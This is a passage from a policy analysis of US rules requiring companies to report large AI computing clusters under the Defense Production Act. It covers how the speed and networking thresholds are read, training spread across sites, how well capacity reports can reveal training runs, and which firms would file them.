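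The legal case for the reporting duty seems strong enough if the purpose is to take an inventory of clusters, since the hardware is part of the industrial capacity that the Act lets the government study. The case is weaker if the purpose is to check whether developers are telling the truth about their training, because BIS would have to explain how checking those statements helps it administer a law about defence production. No court had to settle the matter because of the revocation.

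### The Act's present status

To revive the duty under the DPA, a president would also need the Act to be in force. Congress has reauthorised it at least 53 times since 1950, but it lapsed in October and November 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Congress then extended it to 30 January 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records a further extension, to 30 September.

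The latest extension is part of a stopgap spending act that became law on 2 September 2026 (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the August text for that act, moves the DPA's expiry date to 11 December 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists a few permanent provisions, but the information power in section 705 is not among them. Unless Congress acts again, the legal basis for the 2024 draft will therefore expire on 11 December.

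A long lapse would be surprising, because the government still uses the Act heavily. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reports that the Trump administration turned to it in October 2026 to increase petrol and diesel production. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) criticises this broad use, objecting to an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" under presidents of both parties. Grabow is writing about subsidies for favoured industries, but opponents of cluster reporting could make the same complaint.

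A pending House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to 30 September 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August the Senate had no matching bill. The bill would raise the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000, both for withholding information and for officials who break the confidentiality rules. It would create a subcommittee to study how emerging technologies, possibly including AI and semiconductors, affect national defence. It would also widen the definition of national defence to cover public health emergencies, but the Congressional Research Service's summary lists no change that would settle whether the Act covers civilian computing clusters.

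## How large a cluster had to be before it was reportable

The cluster threshold combined a speed of 10^20 operations per second with a networking condition, and the 2023 order also required the machines to be in one place. A company would have had to interpret each part of this definition to know whether to report its cluster. For some chips, the minimum size of a reportable cluster varies by a factor of nearly nine depending on the interpretation.

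### Converting the speed into chips

A cluster would need about 101,000 H100s to reach the threshold, based on the chip's 16-bit speed of about 989 trillion operations per second. Morrison Foerster got about 50,000 because it used the 16-bit speed on Nvidia's data sheet, 1,979 trillion operations per second, which assumes sparsity.

The H100 can skip the arithmetic on zeros only when they follow a fixed pattern, with two in every group of four numbers. A developer can often set half of a finished model's weights to zero without much loss of quality. This is harder during training, when the weights keep changing, so most training runs never get the speedup from skipping zeros. Epoch AI's *Methodology* warns that Nvidia normally advertises speeds that include this speedup (speeds "with sparsity"), and Epoch AI halves those figures in its own estimates.

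Under the order, a company with 60,000 H100s could have justified calculating their combined speed as either 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second or, with sparsity, 1.2 × 10^20. It would have had to report the cluster only if it used the higher figure, which the 2024 draft ruled out.

The draft did not specify how many bits each number should have. Using fewer bits makes a chip's calculations less precise but lets it do more of them per second. The H100's 8-bit speed without sparsity is also 1,979 trillion operations per second, twice its 16-bit speed. The draft's wording allows 8-bit operations to be counted, which brings the threshold back down to about 50,500 chips.

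Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, pointed out this gap in the week President Biden signed the order. It said the White House most likely meant 16-bit operations, because AI companies usually reported their performance that way. This was a sensible guess in 2023, but Epoch AI now believes that most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers. The legal wording also favours 8-bit, the faster format, because both texts refer to a theoretical maximum for training AI. If developers can train with 8-bit numbers, the 16-bit speed is not the maximum.

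On this reading, the threshold covers smaller clusters each time engineers learn to train with fewer bits. NVIDIA lists three training speeds for its current Rubin chip: 4,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 17,500 trillion at 8 bits and 35,000 trillion at 4 bits, all without sparsity. The number of chips needed to reach 10^20 operations per second varies accordingly:

| Speed counted | H100 chips | Rubin chips |
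|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 101,000 | 25,000 |
| 16-bit with sparsity | 50,500 | Speed not listed |
| 8-bit | 50,500 | 5,700 |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 25,300 | Speed not listed |
| 4-bit | No 4-bit mode | 2,900 |

Nvidia estimates that a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubin chips. At that ratio, a cluster at the threshold would need about 63 megawatts if the rule counted 16-bit operations, but only 7 megawatts if it counted 4-bit ones. Tom's Hardware reports that a pod of 9,600 TPU 8t chips, Google's newest for training, reaches 1.21 × 10^20 operations per second at 4 bits, so every such pod would be reportable if the rule counted 4-bit operations.

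BIS already had a partial solution in its export controls, which score a chip by multiplying its speed by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 therefore gets the same score at 16 bits as at 8. A cluster threshold in these units could have stayed at 101,000 H100s for both formats, and it would come to about 11,400 Rubin chips at either 8 or 4 bits. Naming 16-bit operations in the rule would have been simpler, but a 16-bit figure would understate what a Rubin cluster can do in training, because chip makers now put much of their effort into the shorter formats.

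### The networking test

The networking condition determines which machines count together. Machines are "transitively connected" if a chain of fast links joins them. An engineer could therefore find the edge of a cluster by starting with one machine, adding every machine with a fast enough link to it, and repeating this for each new machine until no more qualified. The company would then add up the machines' computing speeds.

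The number of links does not matter under this procedure. Suppose a company has two halls with 60,000 H100s each and connects them with a single 400 Gbit/s cable. The halls would count as one cluster of 120,000 chips, although one cable is far too slow for conventional training across both. If the company replaced it with a 200 Gbit/s cable, the halls would count as two clusters under the draft, and neither would be reportable if 16-bit operations were counted.

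Neither text specifies whether the networking threshold applies to one link or to a total. The difference rarely matters for purpose-built training clusters. SF Compute, which rents out H100 clusters, calls in its *Cluster Technical Requirements* for eight-chip servers with a 400 Gbit/s connection for each chip, or 3,200 Gbit/s per server. Such a cluster exceeds the draft's 300 Gbit/s threshold on either reading. SF Compute also requires a second, general-purpose network of at least 100 Gbit/s, which might not qualify on its own.

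Newer clusters meet the network-speed threshold more easily. Each chip at Microsoft's Fairwater data centres has an 800 Gbit/s connection to the others, according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025). Nvidia's figures for Rubin imply about 1,800 Gbit/s per chip in each direction.

The ambiguity matters more if a company wants to avoid the rule. It could give each chip two 200 Gbit/s links instead of one 400 Gbit/s link. The chips would exchange the same amount of data, but no single link would exceed 300 Gbit/s. Counting the total for each server would prevent this, but it would also cover much slower networks, since eight links of 50 Gbit/s add up to 400 Gbit/s.

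The total bandwidth of the whole network would be useless as a test. Google Cloud says its Virgo network, which joins up to 134,000 TPU 8t chips, has a capacity of 47 petabits per second (47 million Gbit/s), or about 350 Gbit/s per chip if divided evenly. Bandwidth per chip would have been the most meaningful measure, because it shows how quickly the chips can exchange results during training.

### Training a reportable model below the threshold

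A company could stay below the cluster threshold and still train a model above the model threshold of 10^26 operations. For example, a cluster of about 91,000 H100s has a theoretical speed of 9 × 10^19 operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, it performs 3.6 × 10^19 operations per second and reaches 10^26 operations after 2.8 million seconds, or about 32 days. At the more cautious 34 per cent that Heim and colleagues assumed, it would need 38 days.

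Developers are often willing to train for longer than that. Over 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, about 32,500 H100s are enough, which is less than a third of the cluster threshold.

An honest developer would still have reported the model, but one that concealed the training run and kept its cluster just below the threshold would have reported nothing to BIS. The threshold would have needed to be about 3 × 10^19 operations per second to cover every cluster that could train a reportable model in 90 days at this utilisation.

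### What "single datacenter" left out

The order (Federal Register, 2023) counted only machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter", and it did not define a data centre. Epoch AI treats nearby buildings as one data centre if they have the same hardware owner or facility operator, even if they aren't networked together. Its rule of thumb for "nearby" is less than 10 kilometres apart. A definition like this would have stopped companies from counting neighbouring buildings separately.

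Several developers were training models in more than one data centre by the time of the draft. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5, though the distances between the sites are not public. According to the paper, the practice is likely to spread because developers struggle to get enough power in one place, and they could connect distant sites through the large amount of unused fibre-optic cable in the United States. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds the first Gemini model as an example, and reports that Meta trained its Llama 2 and 3 models in one or two data centres.

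Microsoft has since built sites for this purpose. In autumn 2025 it used a dedicated fibre network to connect its Fairwater data centre in Atlanta to another in Wisconsin, which GeekWire reported was roughly 700 miles away. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the aim as "a network of sites supporting that one job". Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said that training the newest models takes more infrastructure than two data centres can supply. Microsoft does not give the speed of the connection or name any model it trained across the sites.

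Google Cloud says its similar system can join 134,000 TPU 8t chips within one data centre, or more than a million across several, into a single training cluster.

### Training over slow connections

Conventional training has to combine the results from all the chips after every step, so one slow connection holds up the whole run. Microsoft's and Google's systems depend on expensive, very fast connections, but Google DeepMind has developed a method that needs much less bandwidth.

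DeepMind's method, Decoupled DiLoCo, lets each group of chips keep training its own copy of the model while results are being sent. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes dividing the model into 24 fragments and sending one at each step, so each fragment was synchronised once every 24 steps. A separate program, running on ordinary processors, merged the fragments from the different groups and sent back the result. If one group failed, the others kept training.

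*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that a model with 12 billion parameters was trained across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. This was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation. In a simulation of eight data centres, the method cut the required connection speed from 198 Gbit/s to 0.84 Gbit/s. The resulting models had an average test score of 64.1 per cent, about the same as the 64.4 per cent for conventionally trained models.

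These experiments were far smaller than a frontier training run. One run trained a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens (words and parts of words). By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 3 × 10^22 operations, less than 1/3,000 of the order's threshold for models. The researchers used thousands of real chips and only simulated the failures that a cluster of a million or more would suffer. However, results improved predictably between 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, which makes it plausible that the method works at larger scales.

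The team also tested whether a training run could use spare machines. It started with four groups of chips and at times added as many as twelve more, to imitate capacity that becomes free at night. With all twelve added, training took 38 per cent less time. A run like this doesn't use a fixed cluster, so a company could truthfully describe the extra machines as belonging to other clusters with other purposes.

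### Would the draft have covered training across sites?

Microsoft would have had to report both Fairwater sites under either the order or the draft, because each is far above the threshold by itself. Epoch AI puts Atlanta at 769,000 H100-equivalents and put Wisconsin at about 450,000 in spring 2026. The order ruled out treating the two sites as one cluster. Under the draft, Microsoft could have argued that they were separate clusters because the connection between them, which it calls a wide-area network, was not "data center networking".

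Google would have found that argument harder to make. Google Cloud says its Virgo network can extend across several data centres, "removing physical building limitations". If the links between the buildings exceed 300 Gbit/s, the combined cluster is covered by the draft's wording but not by the order's.

The four regions in DeepMind's experiment would not have counted as one cluster under either the draft or the order, because the fastest connection between them, at 5 Gbit/s, was one-sixtieth of the draft's threshold and one-twentieth of the order's. BIS would have had to judge each region separately, and a company that kept each one below 10^20 operations per second would have had nothing to report.

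The draft dropped the single-building condition, but its higher networking level also partly cancelled out the benefit. In the eight-site simulation, conventional training needed 198 Gbit/s, above the order's level of 100 Gbit/s but below the draft's 300. Even the conventional method could therefore have avoided reporting under the draft for a model of that size, though larger models need faster connections.

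*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a developer that replaces one cluster of 100,000 H100s with 20 data centres of 5,000 each. Each centre would have about a twentieth of the threshold speed, and the developer could add as many more as it could afford. The paper concludes that regulators would have to monitor smaller clusters too.

BIS could instead have asked each company for its total computing power across all sites above a low minimum, regardless of the connections between them. Companies keep inventories of their chips, so this would have added little work. It would also have avoided most arguments about where one cluster ends and another begins.

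To split a training run over many small sites, a company has to find land, power, cooling and staff for each one, and use a training method that nobody has publicly shown to work at the frontier. So far, companies have spread their clusters over several sites because they could not get enough power in one place. A regulator therefore could not treat a divided cluster as a sign of evasion, even if dividing it left the company with less to report.

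### Did companies build just below the threshold?

Morrison Foerster expected the order to tempt some companies to build models and clusters just below its thresholds. The law firm pointed out that Nvidia had designed chips to fall just below American export limits.

Epoch AI's data on individual sites give a rough check of whether any exceeded the threshold. Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from 8-bit speed, but most AI chips installed by mid-2026 are, like the H100, about half as fast at 16 bits, so its figures are roughly right for 16-bit speed too. Measured at 16 bits, the threshold is about 101,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lists no site above that level on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump revoked the order.

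The closest was Colossus 1, xAI's data centre in Memphis, which had reached 100,000 H100-equivalents the previous September, about 1 per cent below the threshold. xAI probably did not choose that size to avoid reporting, the behaviour Morrison Foerster had predicted, because it had doubled the site to 200,000 by 17 February 2025. It could hardly have bought and installed another 100,000 chips in the four weeks after the revocation, so it must have started the expansion while the order was in force. A company trying to avoid a report would also have worried that BIS might count sparsity or 8-bit operations, which would have put the site far above the threshold.

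The second-largest site was Google's data centre in Papillion, Nebraska, with 80,000 H100-equivalents. It was still that size in May 2026, long after there was any threshold to avoid, so Google probably had other reasons not to expand it.

These cases are weak evidence against the prediction, because the quarterly reporting duty never began and companies plan large sites years ahead. The leading developers clearly wanted clusters above the threshold. A company that needed less computing power, or had something to hide, would have had more reason to stay below the threshold.

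If a future government restores the reporting duty, it could check whether sites bunch just under the new threshold. Epoch AI's data for 12 June 2026, when no such duty was in force, provide a baseline. Four sites had between 80,000 and 101,000 H100-equivalents, and five had between 101,000 and about 130,000.

### How many sites exceed it now

On the same date, 25 sites on Epoch AI's list were above the 16-bit threshold, up from none 17 months earlier. If BIS had counted 8-bit operations, the threshold would have been about 50,500 H100-equivalents, and the number of sites above it would have risen from six to 34 over the same period.

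Of the 25 sites, 23 are in the United States, and eight companies own the hardware in them. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX's AI division account for 20. The number of companies with something to report would therefore still be within BIS's 2024 estimate of zero to 15, even though the number of sites has grown quickly.

Epoch AI estimates most of these capacities from outside evidence such as satellite images and permits, and it sometimes revises them. In its mid-2026 data, Meta's Prometheus site was the largest, with 760,000 H100-equivalents. Its newer list of the five largest sites omits Prometheus, although the smallest site listed has only 637,000. Even if every estimate were twice the true figure, 13 of the 25 sites would still exceed the 16-bit threshold.

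The list is also incomplete. Epoch AI estimates that it covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent, and the list prioritises large sites. On the other hand, a site above the threshold may contain no single cluster above it, because its machines may belong to several separate networks.

The count will get harder to repeat as Rubin chips arrive. Rubin's 16-bit speed is less than a quarter of its 8-bit speed, so a site using these chips would need about 221,000 of Epoch AI's H100-equivalents to reach the 16-bit threshold.

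The largest sites now far exceed the threshold. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 2, also in Memphis, now holds the record with 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, about 11 times the 16-bit threshold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the leading system would reach 2 × 10^22 operations per second in 2030, 200 times the threshold.

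BIS expected to update the threshold, and wrote in the Federal Register that updates might limit how many more companies the rule would cover as the technology advanced. Raising the threshold would make sense if the government only wanted to follow the few largest clusters, but would be a mistake if it wanted to know who could train a model using more than 10^26 operations. A threshold of 10^21 operations per second would exempt a cluster just below that speed, even though the cluster could train such a model in about three days at 40 per cent utilisation.

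BIS would have had to lower the threshold for that purpose. A threshold of 3 × 10^19 operations per second, enough to cover the 90-day run described above, would have added only about 13 sites to the 25 on Epoch AI's list in June 2026. The true increase would be larger because Epoch AI covers small sites less well, but many of the additional sites belong to companies that would already have been reporting.

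## What a capacity figure can and cannot show about training

A regulator that knows how fast a company's cluster is can work out the most training the company could have done on it:

training compute ≤ theoretical speed × utilisation × time

A cluster exactly at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second, running at 40 per cent utilisation, can perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in a 90-day quarter (about 7.8 million seconds). That is about three times the 10^26 operations at which the 2023 order required a developer to report a model. At 100 per cent utilisation, which no large training run achieves, the cluster would perform 7.8 × 10^26 operations.

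A capacity report gives only the speed. The regulator can choose the period, but it has to assume a utilisation, and the right assumption depends on its purpose. To show that a training run was impossible, it should assume 100 per cent, so that the company can't object that its engineers are unusually efficient. A lower figure is better for judging what a company could realistically have done. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 per cent for the main stage of training on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. Although these figures weren't measured, they suggest that 40 per cent is fairly generous.

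The limit also depends on when the machines were running, which matters for companies that grow quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1,743,000 a year later. If growth was steady, capacity rose by about 46 per cent each quarter, and a figure from the start of a quarter would have been nearly a third too low by the end. A regulator that wants to rule out a training run therefore needs the capacity at the end of the period.

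### Three worked cases

Suppose a company has one cluster with a speed of 10^18 operations per second, about that of 1,000 H100s, and the regulator suspects it of training a model with 10^26 operations last quarter. Even at 100 per cent utilisation, the cluster could have performed only 7.8 × 10^24 operations in that time, about a thirteenth of what the model needed. If the cluster used Rubin chips and the company declared their 16-bit speed, it would run 8.75 times as fast at 4 bits, but could still have performed no more than 6.8 × 10^25 operations. The company therefore did not train the model on this cluster, though it might have used rented machines or a cluster it never declared.

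BIS could rarely have used this reasoning, because companies did not have to report clusters nearly that small, and a cluster just under the reporting threshold could train a reportable model.

Suppose a company with a single cluster of 10^20 operations per second claims to have trained a model with 10^27 operations during the quarter. The cluster apparently could not have done this even at full speed. The company may have rented extra machines, begun the run in an earlier quarter or failed to declare a second cluster. It may also have declared the cluster's 16-bit speed and then trained with 8-bit numbers. On Rubin chips, the 8-bit speed is more than four times the 16-bit speed, so the cluster could perform nearly 1.4 × 10^27 operations in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, enough for the claim to be true. The regulator would need to know which number format the declared speed refers to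 before treating the mismatch as evidence.

A claim of 5 × 10^26 operations would imply a utilisation of 64 per cent, which is high enough to ask about but not impossible.

Companies have little reason to exaggerate their training to a regulator, so finding a training figure too large for the declared hardware is more useful when the figure comes from someone else. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of many published models, and a regulator could compare these estimates with the hardware each developer has declared. If a model needed more compute than that hardware could deliver, the developer must have used other machines, and the regulator can ask where they are.

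In the third case, a company with a cluster of 10^20 operations per second declares that its largest training run of the quarter took 9 × 10^25 operations. That is about 29 per cent of the 3.1 × 10^26 available over the quarter at 40 per cent utilisation. The company might have trained on the whole cluster for 26 days and then used it to serve customers, or trained on 29 per cent of the chips for the whole quarter. The declaration might also be false. The company might have used the remaining capacity for an undeclared second run of 2 × 10^26 operations, or carried out a single run of 3.1 × 10^26 and understated it by more than two-thirds. The capacity report would be identical in all four situations.

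A capacity figure can show that a company has claimed more training than its machines could have done, but a developer with something to hide would claim too little, which the figure can't show.

The limit also becomes less useful as companies grow. At the end of 2025, SpaceX's AI division had an estimated 615,000 H100-equivalents, the least of the five leading developers that Epoch AI compared. At 40 per cent utilisation, that was enough for about 19 training runs of 10^26 operations in 90 days, and OpenAI's capacity was enough for about 54. If either company reported a run at a tenth of its true size, its total capacity would give a regulator no reason to doubt the report.

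### What else developers do with their chips

A large unexplained remainder would be more suspicious if developers normally spent most of their capacity on training the models they release. They don't. Several other activities compete for the same chips:

- Serving users, which means running finished models to answer their requests.
- Experiments, including trial runs at various sizes and models that the company never releases.
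- Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts.
- Generating data, as when one model writes text for training another.
- Idle time, when chips are broken, waiting as spares or newly installed.

Some owners also rent part of their capacity to other companies, as SpaceX now does to Anthropic and Google.

Companies seldom publish how they divide their computing power, so the best figures come from stock-market filings and press reports. Denain and Wu compared what three developers spent on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of their final training runs, which produced the released models. Two of the three, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Epoch AI based its 2025 figures for Anthropic on press reports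 of $4.1 billion for training models and a profit margin that implied $2.7 billion for serving users. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) gives a more recent split from the company's own filing.

| Developer and period | What the estimate divides | Estimated split |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | R&D computing, about $5 billion | Final training runs 9.6%, other R&D 90.4% |
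| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | R&D computing, $141 million | Final training runs 22.6%, other R&D 77.4% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | R&D computing, $216 million | Final training runs 12.3%, other R&D 87.7% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | All computing | R&D and serving users, about half each |
| Anthropic, 2025 | All computing, about $6.8 billion | R&D 60%, serving users 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | All computing, $8.9 billion | Mostly R&D, less than a third serving users |

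Final training runs are an even smaller share of a company's total spending on computing, which includes serving users. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on serving users in 2024, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI. With that included, final training runs made up about 7 per cent of the company's computing spending.

These are shares of spending, and the shares of operations may be rather different. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because jobs fail and chips wait while researchers decide what to try next. If final runs took 10 per cent of the R&D budget at 30 per cent utilisation, and everything else ran at 15 per cent, final runs would account for about 18 per cent of the operations. The estimates are also uncertain. Training one of MiniMax's Hailuo video models could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million, and leaving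 those models out lowers MiniMax's share from 22.6 to 12.2 per cent.

Even with these corrections, a regulator should expect most of a developer's capacity to go to something other than a final run. The company in the third case, which declared a run that used 29 per cent of its capacity, would therefore look normal, or even unusually focused on training, whether or not it had concealed a run of 2 × 10^26 operations in the other 71 per cent.

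A regulator can't work out training from capacity by applying a standard percentage either. The three shares of R&D spending differ by a factor of more than two. Anthropic's share for serving users apparently fell from 40 per cent in 2025 to less than a third in the first half of 2026, although the two figures come from different methods. Growth in a developer's capacity also doesn't show that its next model took more training. According to Epoch AI, the final training run for OpenAI's GPT-5 used less computing than the one for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though the company's capacity was growing and its R&D spending on computing was rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

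All the developers in the table rented most or all of their computing power, so other companies billed them for it. Much less is known about developers whose parent companies own the machines. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind was using between 1.0 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and its range for Meta's main AI laboratory is proportionally wider. Exact capacity reports from Google and Meta would not narrow these ranges much, because they would not show how each parent divides its chips.

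### Capacity reports and job-level records compared

In the third case, a job-level record could settle the matter. Suppose an outside provider's log showed that the developer had used all 101,000 H100s from 3 to 29 January and that other customers had used them after that. At 40 per cent utilisation, those 26 days come to 9 × 10^25 operations, which matches the developer's declaration. If the log instead showed one uninterrupted job on every chip until the end of March, the developer would have to explain why it had declared only 9 × 10^25.

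The two kinds of evidence differ in almost every field:

| Field | Capacity report | Cloud provider's record |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Whoever holds the machines | The customer, who may have given false details |
| Start and end | When the machines arrive, but nothing about jobs | When the customer had the chips |
| Chips used | All the chips in the cluster | The chips assigned to the customer |
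| Duration | None | Hours of use |
| Purpose | None | An inference from traffic and load |
| Code, data and model | None | None |
| Future use | Clusters planned for the next six months, under the 2024 draft | Only what the customer has already reserved |

The identity field is of limited use for a company like Google, because Google is the holder whether the machines are used by DeepMind, the search engine or an outside cloud customer.

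Cloud records have weaknesses too. Heim and colleagues note that providers bill some customers by the second or hour, but that others reserve machines for days or months. A bill for reserved machines covers the time they were available to the customer, regardless of how the customer used them. If a developer reserves an entire cluster of 100,000 chips for a year, the bill shows little more than the cluster's capacity and the customer's name. It would not show whether the developer trained one model, trained fifty or served users.

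To learn more, the provider has to look at how the machines behaved. Heim and colleagues note that chips have counters that record how many instructions they carry out, though a provider may need the manufacturer's software to read them. The provider can also measure how much data moves through each chip's memory and between machines. Traffic between two machines suggests that they are working on the same job, so these readings can help distinguish one large training run from many small ones.

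These measurements still don't reveal the code or data, so the provider can't check, for example, whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues consider routine inspection of customers' code and data unacceptable, and hope security features in newer chips will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing the rest of their code and data.

Reinforcement learning may make the purpose of a job harder to infer. During this kind of training, a model spends much of its time generating answers, as it does when serving users, so the chips may behave similarly in both cases. Internet traffic is still a clue, since the training can take place entirely inside the data centre. But a model that learns by browsing websites would also produce outside traffic.

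### Notice before training begins

Capacity reports have a clear advantage over records of jobs because they can arrive before the job starts. A cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second needs about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations at 40 per cent utilisation, so a provider that bills monthly might send its first invoice as the run was ending. Under the 2024 draft, a company expecting a cluster in September would have told BIS in April.

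The draft also required developers to announce training runs planned for the next six months. But a developer can deny or change such plans more easily than it can deny having ordered 100,000 chips. BIS would have known about the cluster even if the developer had said it was for serving users.

The regulator could use those months to ask what the company intended to do with the machines and how it would protect the resulting model from theft. It could also ask the company to keep detailed logs from the first day. This may be the most valuable request, because nobody can fully reconstruct a log that the company never kept. Heim and colleagues similarly warn that developers who are breaking the law may keep inadequate records unless the law requires adequate ones.

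Advance notice works best for the first training run on a new cluster. Once the machines are in place, the company can start another run at any time without acquiring more hardware, so a notice about hardware would not reveal it. The regulator would at least know which companies could start such a run, and could ask them the same questions at regular intervals.

A list of large clusters would also help investigators trace a dangerous model of unknown origin. If they estimated that training it had taken 3 × 10^26 operations, they could start with the companies that had enough hardware to do this in a plausible time. There would be few enough of these companies to question individually, though investigators would also have to consider stolen models, foreign developers and training across many smaller clusters.

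Capacity reports also cover machines that no cloud provider bills for. Even a rough upper limit on how much training those machines could do is useful, mainly because it gives the regulator a reason to ask for more information.

### Adding utilisation and totals by use

The simplest addition would be the cluster's average utilisation over the quarter, which would replace the regulator's assumption with a number from the company. Suppose the company in the third case reports an average of 25 per cent instead of the assumed 40. The cluster would then have performed about 1.9 × 10^26 operations. Subtracting the declared run leaves about 1.0 × 10^26, still just enough for a second run at the model threshold.

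The total would fall below 10^26 only if average utilisation were under 13 per cent. A company that has spent billions of dollars on chips will try hard to keep them busier than that. Knowing average utilisation would therefore give a tighter limit, but would seldom rule out a reportable training run on a cluster this large.

A company could also report how it had divided its computing among different uses. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a detailed system for this. The system is meant to verify a slowdown in AI development by measuring how much computing each company devotes to making its models more capable, but a regulator could also use much of it to look for undeclared training.

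Under their proposal, each company would keep a database of all the chip-hours it used. The entry for a research job would list the job's owner, chip type, times, code and datasets, and link to any other jobs it had started. The company would then convert the different chips to a common unit, sort the jobs by purpose and estimate how much capacity had been idle. Every two weeks or so, it would publish the totals, its method and an estimated error rate, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as not improving capabilities. An outside auditor would check the results.

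A reader could not tell from the published totals alone whether anyone had trained a reportable model. Dean and Larsen's main research category combines experiments, data generation and the training of more capable models, so 2 × 10^26 operations in that category could be one large run or a thousand small ones. Some operations also belong in two categories. When a company trains a model on its conversations with customers, the operations that generated those conversations both served users and produced training data. Dean and Larsen count this overlap separately.

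A developer could most easily hide a training run under "experiments". By Denain and Wu's estimate, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's R&D spending on computing in 2024 went to something other than final runs, so a very large total for experiments would not look odd. The regulator would need records of individual jobs, with their dates and numbers of chips, to find out whether one of those experiments was a full-scale training run.

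One objection to proposals like this is that they amount to job-level reporting by the developer itself. On this view, a regulator that ends up reading the developer's logs might as well have asked for them at the start, and it still has only the developer's word that they are complete. The objection is right about the content, since Dean and Larsen's database would contain more than a cloud provider's records, including code and data. Dean and Larsen also accept that executives might deceive the auditor, or that staff might conspire without the leadership's knowledge.

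But a declared capacity makes the logs harder to falsify, because they then have to account for every chip in the cluster for the whole quarter. Otherwise, a developer could delete a run of 2 × 10^26 operations and nobody outside would know. With a declared capacity, deleting that run would leave a gap of nearly two-thirds of the operations the cluster could perform in the quarter at 40 per cent utilisation. The developer would have to describe those chips as idle or invent other work for them, and an auditor could check either claim. If the developer said the chips had been serving users, for example, the auditor could compare that with the number of requests customers had paid for.

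More people would also have to take part in the deception. Dean and Larsen expect that if false disclosures carried real penalties, chief executives and boards would check the figures internally to avoid making false statements. They suggest reporting the figures first in the safety frameworks that developers must publish under California's SB 53, and later in financial disclosures or under rules with stronger penalties.

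A regulator that only wanted to find large training runs could ask for less, such as a list of every job that used more than, say, a tenth of the cluster for over a week, with logs retained for the rest. A run of 10^26 operations on a cluster at the reporting threshold would almost certainly appear on this list, since it would take 289 days on a tenth of the chips. The company could try to evade the requirement by splitting the run into shorter jobs, each continuing where the last one stopped, so the rule would have to count such a series as a single job.

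The error an auditor could tolerate also depends on the size of the company. Dean and Larsen believe that thorough auditing could limit the error in their totals to about 6 per cent, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's computing, the error would be about 1.9 × 10^25 operations a quarter for a cluster at the threshold, far too few for a reportable run, and 1.1 × 10^26 for SpaceX's AI division at its estimated end-of-2025 size. An error small enough for measuring a general slowdown could therefore still conceal a reportable model at the largest developers.

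Some of this reporting has begun voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of computing power as one of three measures that the company has started to share. The company also promises to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that, in one week, safety work took about 6 per cent of the R&D computing and research carried out by AI took about 12 per cent. Neither percentage isolates a training run, and a regulator would need to know the total R&D computing to convert either one into a number of operations.

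Anthropic's cloud providers could confirm that total from their bills. If DeepMind published similar percentages, only its parent company, Google, could confirm its total.

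## Who reports when building, chips and use belong to different companies

When Google runs its own chips in its own data centre, it is clearly the company that would file a capacity report. Other developers divide the work among several firms. According to Converge Digest, Anthropic's expansion alone uses three arrangements: data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft; smaller cloud companies such as Fluidstack and CoreWeave; and chips paid for by private lenders.

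A large site has five roles to fill:

- The landlord owns the building and usually supplies power and cooling.
- The chip owner has legal title to the machines.
- The operator installs the machines, connects them and keeps them running.
- The user decides what jobs they run.
- The financier provides the money, and may have a claim on the machines if the payments stop.

One company may fill all five roles, or five companies may fill one each.

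### What "acquire", "develop" and "possess" cover

The 2023 order applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster, but it did not specify which role each verb covered. The 2024 draft in the Federal Register defined twelve terms, but not "possession". One of the twelve, "knowledge", does not appear in the draft's reporting provisions.

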